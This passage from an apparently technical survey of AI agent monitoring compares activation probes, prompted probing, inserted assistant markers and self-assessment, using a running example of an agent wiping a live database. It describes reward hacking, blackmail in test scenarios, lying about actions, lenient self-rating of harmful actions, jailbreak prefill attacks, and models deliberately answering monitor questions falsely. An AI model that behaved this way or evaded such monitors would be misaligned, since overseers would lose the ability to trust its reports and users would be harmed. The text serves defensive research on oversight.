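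The same finding raises a problem for monitoring, because both passages are about cheating and the model was only reading them. An agent that opens a bug report about a gamed benchmark could produce a high score without cheating. Restricting the probe to tokens the agent writes would remove that source of false alarms, but an honest agent might still set off the probe by writing that a hard-coded answer would pass the tests and that it should not use one. A high score shows that the model is representing the idea of cheating. Goodfire's title makes the stronger claim that models "know" when they are reward hacking, which requires the representation to be about the model's own conduct.

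Different hacks should also become detectable at different times. An agent might reason about hidden tests many steps before it writes its solution, which would leave time to pause the run, one of the uses Goodfire proposes. An agent that copies a solution from memory may show no sign until it starts to write.

The high rate of hacking makes it easier for a monitor to score well on some measures, such as the share of its alarms that are correct. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of hacks and flags 5% of honest runs. If half of all runs contain a hack, 95% of its alarms are correct, but that share falls to 15% if only 1% of runs contain one. Frequent hacking also makes the false positive rate harder to measure. At a 96% hack rate, a developer would need 25,000 runs to collect 1,000 honest ones. Goodfire sells interpretability software for language models, so it has a commercial interest in the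 probes' success.

### Probes that read the situation

In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi asked whether probes can warn of misbehaviour before a model produces it. They tested three methods on three models. Each method looked promising at first but failed a stricter test.

The first method used the direction that separates a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from the original model. It distinguished the two perfectly (AUROC 1.000), but its score never crossed the threshold at the 143 points checked just before the assistant's turn, or in the 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe beginning it was given. If those 342 cases were independent, the true detection rate is very likely below 3/342, or about 0.9%. The direction seems to reflect which version of the model is running, which is of little use for predicting the model's next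 action.

For the second method, Fomin and colleagues again supplied unsafe beginnings, this time to Llama-3.1-8B, and trained probes on the activation at the last supplied token. The probes identified the prompt's domain almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999). The best probe for predicting what the model would do next had an AUROC of 0.801, but it was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. When the researchers trained a probe on one domain and tested it on another, five of the six combinations gave no improvement.

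An AUROC of 0.8 can come entirely from the domain. Suppose a model continues unsafely on 80% of 100 cybersecurity prompts and 20% of 100 medical prompts. A probe that detects only the domain gives every cybersecurity prompt the same high score and every medical prompt the same low one. The chance that a random unsafe case scores higher than a random safe one is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and they tie with probability 0.32. Counting each tie as half gives

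AUROC = 0.64 + 0.32 / 2 = 0.80

Within either domain, the same probe is no better than chance.

Similar doubts apply to a set of probes that read activations just before a tool call. *Rogue AI agents*, a post by an interpretability researcher, describes training them on NVIDIA's examples of agents using tools over several steps. On held-out examples, the probes predicted how risky the call was with 90.3% accuracy in GPT-OSS 20B and 88.5% in Gemma 3 27B. They were less accurate at predicting whether the agent needed a tool at all, at 75.3% and 71.4%. The features associated with the predictions included password changes, account permissions and security settings, which could just be topics in the transcript. The post notes that the probes may partly recover evidence already in the text.

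In their third method, Fomin and colleagues applied emotion vectors to Gemma-3-27B in a scenario where the model could use a tool to commit blackmail. The readings made sense as emotions. However, when two versions of the scenario began with the same text, the activations were indistinguishable until the inputs first differed. Causal attention guarantees this, so the readings could not have predicted which version would follow.

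The researchers also steered the model with the emotion vectors, and the effects looked less specific to emotion when compared with those of directions for unrelated subjects, such as cats, weather, sports and geography. This comparison is a useful check on experiments like the one where adding the "desperate" vector made Claude more likely to commit blackmail. Such a result is evidence about desperation in particular only if unrelated concepts have a smaller effect at the same strength.

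### How to test for a coming action

Before the first token of a reply, an activation can depend only on the prompt. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different actions, and even a perfect probe at P3 can only estimate how likely each one is. In the version of that scenario where Claude resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs, the activation at the assistant marker is the same in every run, so the best possible probe there would always return 0.22. That is a good estimate of risk, but a monitor can separate the runs that end in blackmail from the others only at P4, once the replies have begun to differ.

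A developer should therefore check that the probe at P3 tracks how likely the model is to misbehave, including among prompts on the same topic. At P4, the probe should distinguish between runs that began with the same prompt, before the harmful command is complete.

In the running example, a probe that scores highly when the agent is about to wipe live data might instead be detecting the shared database or the word "clear". Testing the probe on four kinds of run can show which of these it detects.

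| Databases | Agent's next step | Probe for the setting | Probe for the command | Probe for the coming damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Clears staging | High | High | High |
| Shared | Warns the user | High | Low | Low |
| Separate | Clears staging | Low | High | Low |
| Separate | Asks for confirmation | Low | Low | Low |

A dataset with only the first and last rows can't distinguish the three probes, but it is the easiest kind to collect because careless actions and dangerous settings occur together in recorded accidents. The second and third rows matter most. To get the second, a developer can run the same prompt many times and keep the runs in which the agent noticed the problem.

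The probe should then pass tests on hazards and tools that were absent from its training data, where Fomin and colleagues' probes mostly failed. It should also beat a text-only classifier. Showing that the model uses the direction requires a steering test with unrelated directions as controls.

A probe that fails these tests can still help to prevent the accident. At P4 the command is in plain text, and a simple rule can recognise that it clears a database. But the command doesn't show that the live site uses the same database. A probe that detects only this fact could make the monitor hold the command, even though it doesn't predict the agent's behaviour. The monitor would also hold the command if the user had already heard the warning and moved the live data elsewhere, so it would need a second check before refusing to run it.

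## Appending a question so that the model makes the judgment

If the agent never connects the note with the request, no probe at P2, P3 or P4 can find a judgment of danger, because the model hasn't made one. On a third view of timing, models make many judgments only on demand, so the monitor should ask for the one it needs. This elicited computation happens at P5, after the agent has written the command but before any software runs it. The monitor appends a question such as "Would this command damage a live system?" and samples what follows.

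An agent that treats the command as routine has little reason to look back forty steps, but the question gives it one. Words such as "live system" can help attention find the note, and the question's tokens pass through all the layers, which gives the model more computation to draw the conclusion. A probe at P5 could therefore catch a danger that the agent overlooked. This can't help if a summary has already replaced the note and left out the shared database.

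The monitor can run a probe on the activation just before the answer, compare the model's scores for "Yes" and "No", or let the model write out an assessment.

### Prompted probing

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, compared a probe of this kind with its main alternatives at OpenAI, calling the method prompted probing. They used an earlier version of GPT-4o to test whether monitors could detect harassment and violence in expert-labelled passages, wrong answers to factual questions, and positive film reviews. For the factual task, they kept only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five.

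Their main template gives the passage, asks whether it contains, for example, violence, and then opens the assistant's turn. A linear probe reads the last token. A second template also names the category before the passage, but this improved the results only slightly, which is consistent with Waldis and colleagues' finding that an instruction placed first barely changes what a text's own tokens encode. Naming the category only after the passage saves a lot of computation, because the model can process the passage once and reuse that work for every category. With a 5,000-token conversation, ten categories and 50 tokens of instructions for each, the monitor processes 5,000 + 10 × 50 = 5,500 tokens. If the category comes first, it processes 10 × 5,050 = 50,500.

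| Method | Extra computation in use | Effect of labelled training data |
|---|---|---|
| The model's "Yes" or "No" | A second pass over the passage, plus the question | Needs none, and examples in the prompt did not help |
| Prompted probe | The same | Generally the best method when labels are scarce |
| Sparse-autoencoder probe, maximum over all tokens | The autoencoder on every token | Comparable to the prompted probe when labels are plentiful |
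| Plain probe on the last token | Almost none | Furthest behind the prompted probe when labels are scarce |

With enough labels, any of the three probes could beat the model's own answer. The difference was largest for wrong factual answers, so the activations held information about the model's errors that was missing from its "Yes" or "No" answer. The autoencoder itself took a lot of compute, since Tillman and Mossing trained it on about 144 billion tokens before using it for any of these tasks.

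Probes trained on English passages were also tested on other languages, and probes trained on single messages were tested on longer conversations. Prompted probes transferred at least as well as plain probes that were similarly accurate on data like their training data. The autoencoder probes transferred worse than plain probes in two of four comparisons.

The autoencoder probe pools features from the passage's own tokens, which the model computed without seeing any question. If this probe can match the prompted probe, the question probably adds little information. The question may mainly gather what the model already represents into one token, where a probe can find it with few examples. However, whether a passage contains violence usually depends on the passage alone, so a model can judge this as it reads. The experiments don't test a danger that depends on combining a note with a later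 request, where a question could contribute more.

The comparison with the plain probe also has a confound. In the templates that Tillman and Mossing print, the plain passage ends inside the user's message, while the prompted version ends with an assistant marker. Part of the benefit may come from the marker.

Their test probably understates how well the model's own answer performs, since they made little effort to improve the prompt's wording and did not let the model reason first. They also report that a much smaller model, fine-tuned for moderation, matched or slightly beat their best method on harassment and violence. Prompted probing is therefore more useful for properties that nobody has trained a dedicated classifier to detect.

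The probes in *Did you lie?* (2026) detect lying by reading the token where a model answers "yes" or "no" to a question about whether it lied in its last message. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary replies, the median balanced accuracy across models was 0.82 on a benchmark of various kinds of deception. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies the probe catches and the share of honest answers it does not flag, so guessing gives 0.5.

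### Inserting an assistant marker during the reply

A monitor can also prompt a judgment without a question. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) inserted the assistant marker partway through a reply, as if a new reply were about to begin, and trained a linear probe on the activation at one of the marker's tokens. For training data, they sampled 20,000 benign replies and 10,000 harmful ones every 25 tokens, up to 500 tokens, which gave 600,000 activations.

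On held-out replies, the probe at the inserted marker was more than 99.5% accurate in every model family tested. A probe on the last generated token did substantially worse at every layer. As the replies grew longer, harmful and harmless text became easier to separate at the marker but harder at the last generated token.

The last generated token is hard to probe because its activation also represents the token itself and helps determine the next word, whereas the inserted marker is the same every time. The choice of marker matters, though. In Llama-3.1-8B, inserting the single word "assistant" worked far better than inserting a newline, presumably because the model has learned in training to decide at the marker whether to refuse.

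Zhang and colleagues say the model's awareness of harm is already present in the reply and is "unlocked" by the marker. Their experiment can't establish this, because the marker's tokens can attend to the whole reply and pass through every layer, so the model may be making the judgment for the first time at the marker. Either account could explain an example from Gemma 2 in which features linked to refusal were almost inactive throughout a harmful reply and rose sharply at the inserted marker.

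The probe also did well against attacks in which someone supplies the first 500 tokens of a harmful reply for the model to continue. On its own, Gemma-2-9B refused to continue at most 1.3% of the time on each of four benchmarks. The probe flagged 99.7% to 100% of these attacks, while Llama Guard 4, a separate safety classifier, flagged 91.0% to 94.9%. The probe flagged only 0.4% of the harmless but alarming questions in XSTest.

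These detection rates may be too favourable. The researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests, then used it to write both the harmful training replies and the openings for the attacks. The benign replies came from other sources, so a probe could succeed partly by recognising the GPT model's style. Tests with jailbreak prompts are better evidence because the target model writes the replies itself. With a check every 25 tokens, the probe cut the jailbreaks' success rate on Gemma-2-9B from more than 50% to 2%.

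In another version of the method, the model writes up to 20 tokens after the marker, and the system stops the reply if those tokens contain a refusal. This works only if the model is still inclined to refuse. This version did worse on a DeepSeek reasoning model, where the probe still detected nearly all the attacks. After Gemma was fine-tuned on harmful replies, the probe still flagged about 90% of attacks with 100-token openings. The activations at the marker therefore seem to represent harm in the text, not only an upcoming refusal.

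Each check adds about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes of memory, however long the reply is, because the model reuses its cache. A separate classifier of similar size needs almost 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes to read a 10,000-token reply. Checking every 25 tokens adds one short pass for every 25 that generate text, or about 4% more passes.

An inserted marker doesn't specify a topic, which limits its use in the running example. It prompts the model to reconsider whether to help, but nothing in it refers to databases, and a command to clear staging looks harmless. The marker is also less informative about some other properties. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the ordinary assistant marker was the best position for predicting when a model would signal that it thought it was being tested, but the best probe there had a median AUROC of only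 0.661 across four benchmarks.

### Anthropic's self-assessment

Anthropic's self-assessment, in use since June 2026, elicits a judgment in the same way but reads the model's written answer instead of its activations. Zhang, Xia and colleagues explain in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (2026) that the system appends a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, along the lines of "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation". Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, and whether Claude refused. It also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation.

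At a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of high-priority conversations. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so a harmful conversation that both systems miss isn't counted as a miss, and one that only self-assessment catches is counted as a false positive. Anthropic's Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

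A written answer has an advantage over a probe when a judgment takes several steps. In the running example, the model has to find the note, work out that the live site uses the staging database, and conclude that the command would destroy live data. With a probe at the end of the question, the model has to do all this in one pass through the layers, whereas it can work through a written answer in steps. The monitor could prompt the model to state the relevant facts before its verdict. However, Anthropic's assessment runs after the response, so an agent's monitor would have to hold each risky command until the answer was ready.

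### The cost of reusing the cache

When a question is added to the end of a 50,000-token transcript, the model can reuse the keys and values already in the cache. If the question and answer together take 60 tokens, the model processes only those 60, while a separate monitor that rereads the transcript processes 50,060.

The saving in computation is a little smaller than those numbers suggest, because each new token has to attend to the whole transcript. For a model with N weights, L layers and activations of d numbers, a token with n tokens before it needs roughly

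2N + 4Ldn

operations. The first part is for the model's weights and the second for attention. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with L = 80 and d = 8,192, a token at the end of the transcript needs 0.14 trillion operations for the weights and 0.13 trillion for attention. When a monitor rereads the transcript, a token has 25,000 others before it on average, so the attention part is half as large.

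| Monitor | Tokens processed | Operations (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| The same 70B model, reusing its cache | 60 | 16 |
| A separate 8B model that rereads everything | 50,060 | 1,460 |
| A separate 70B model that rereads everything | 50,060 | 10,300 |

Reusing the cache takes about 630 times less computation than rereading with a model of the same size, and about 90 times less than rereading with the small model. Some monitors do reread on this scale. In Anthropic's hierarchical summarisation, a separate model reads prompts and replies of up to hundreds of thousands of tokens and condenses each pair to a few hundred tokens.

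Writing an answer takes longer than the operation count suggests. If the question is 20 tokens long and the answer is 40, the model can process the question in one pass, but it writes the answer one token at a time. For each answer token, it has to read about 16 gigabytes of cache, at 320 KiB per cached token. A probe at the end of the question needs only the pass over the question.

The full saving also depends on the cache still being in memory. If the operator has to use a stored cache at a tenth of the per-token price of fresh processing, the 50,000 cached tokens cost as much as 5,000 new ones, and the check is only about ten times cheaper than rereading.

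A separate monitor can also keep its own cache. In the 88,000-token agent run described earlier, rereading the whole transcript after every step took about 1.8 million tokens. A monitor with its own cache would process each new piece of text once and ask its question forty times, for a total of 88,000 + 40 × 60 = 90,400 tokens. Asking the agent itself would still take far fewer tokens, 2,400, but the gap is much smaller than with full rereading.

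### Judgments that played no part in the behaviour

A positive result at P5 may reflect a judgment that the model made only because it was asked. If the agent answers that its command would destroy live data, that doesn't show that it recognised the danger when it wrote the command.

This matters a lot if the developer wants to know whether the agent meant to cause harm, but not if the aim is to prevent the accident, because the command is equally destructive either way. The monitor can compare the two positions because, with causal attention, a question at P5 doesn't change the activations at P4. If the danger is decodable at both positions, that suggests the model already represented it before the question. If it is decodable only at P5, the agent probably overlooked the note, although the probe at P4 could have missed a representation in another form. Only an intervention at P4 could show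 that the judgment affected the command.

### False answers

A model may also answer wrongly about itself even when it has the relevant information. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered OLMo 3 32B's activations at one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, a probe at the answer position was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's answer was right 11.1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. In the released base model, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%. The probe had learned from 288 labelled trials and the model had no examples, so the early gap may show mainly that the model had not yet learned to answer such questions.

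Rubin and colleagues also found that a signal can be present when the prompt contains no question. In networks with random, untrained weights, a probe on later, unaltered tokens identified the changed sentence in up to 31.5% of cases, compared with 11.5% in a control without the change. An untrained network makes no judgments, so this signal is only a trace of the change that attention spreads to later tokens. A correct answer about such a trace doesn't imply that the model can report why it chose a command.

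*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that models judge their own actions leniently. Ten models rated code and computer actions for correctness or risk. In a coding test, ratings made in a fresh context separated working patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.89 when a model rated its own patch in the same turn, and to 0.92 when it did so in the next turn. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context and 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias.

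Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. The bias arose when the code appeared in the assistant's part of the conversation, and it was usually strongest when the model had actually written the code. Khullar and colleagues warn that this can hide the problem from developers. When a model rated another model's patches as if they were its own, the AUROC stayed at 0.99, so a test on a fixed set of examples would have missed the decline.

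Appending a question to the live transcript creates exactly these conditions, and Khullar and colleagues expect that sharing a cache to save computation will make monitoring worse. One remedy is to copy the transcript into a user's message in a new context, as Tillman and Mossing did in their experiments, but the model then has to process it all again. The bias may matter less for Anthropic's system, which looks mainly for harmful requests from users, than for the running example, where the agent would be judging its own command. Khullar and colleagues did not study long agent runs or test whether a probe at P5 would show the same bias as the written rating.

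O'Shei (2026) raises a related objection in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*. A prompt that persuades a model to help with something harmful may also persuade it that the conversation was acceptable, whereas a separate monitor does not share the model's compromised state. The argument is plausible, but O'Shei gives no evidence for it, and Any-Depth Alignment's results against jailbreaks count somewhat against it because those models could still recognise harm in text they had been persuaded to write. O'Shei recommends using self-assessment alongside controls that the model cannot talk its way around.

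A capable model could also answer falsely on purpose. Tillman and Mossing point out that a monitoring question might trigger this, because it reveals that the model is being checked. A plain probe adds no text, so it gives no such cue. They take their good results on wrong factual answers as a sign that this is not yet a problem, but GPT-4o had no obvious incentive to hide those errors. Reading activations at P5 gives some protection against a false answer, as long as the probe still works when the model is trying to deceive. A developer would have to test this on models trained to lie about their actions.

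### The wording of the question

The question determines much of what the monitor can find. With "Would this command damage a live system?", the monitor may detect the shared database but could miss a command that leaks customers' addresses. The broader question "Is anything wrong here?" covers both, but it gives the model less guidance for attending to a note from forty steps earlier.

Small changes in a question's wording seem to matter less than what the question asks about. *Did you lie?* compared its original question with two others, which asked whether the model had been honest and whether its answer was truthful. The median balanced accuracy was 0.82 for the original and 0.79 for each of the others, and the best wording varied from model to model. All three questions concern the same property, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a question asks about the wrong property.

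Each question takes little compute because of the cache, so a developer can append many. Twenty questions, at 60 tokens each including the answer, add 1,200 tokens to a 50,000-token transcript, or 2.4%. Each question should branch separately from the same cache so that its answer doesn't influence the others. The developer would also have to set all twenty thresholds together to control false alarms.

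A question can also suggest its own answer. The words "damage a live system" activate ideas of damage even when the transcript is about fixing a spelling mistake. Training a probe on harmless transcripts that end with the same question easily corrects this, because the probe learns to ignore whatever the wording always adds. A written answer can't be corrected this way, so its threshold should be set using harmless transcripts that received exactly the same question.

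### Placing and discarding the question

A question at the start of a run becomes part of the context for every later token. An agent that reads "Would any command damage a live system?" may take more care, or it may hide what it is doing. Either way, the monitor no longer observes the run that would have happened without the question. A developer who wants a more careful agent may welcome the change, but should treat the question as an instruction rather than a measurement.

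A question appended to the transcript can't affect anything the model has already computed. The system can copy or share the existing cache, add the question on a separate branch, read the result, and delete the branch. The agent then continues from the original cache, unaffected by the question. If the system leaves the question and answer in the transcript, later tokens can attend to them, so a question asked after step 10 could influence the command at step 41.

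When the answer reveals a real danger, the monitor can pass it on to the agent by holding the command and adding a message to the main transcript that the live site uses the staging database. The agent can then warn the user. The developer's logs should record that the warning followed an intervention, so that nobody counts it as evidence that the agent noticed the danger unaided.
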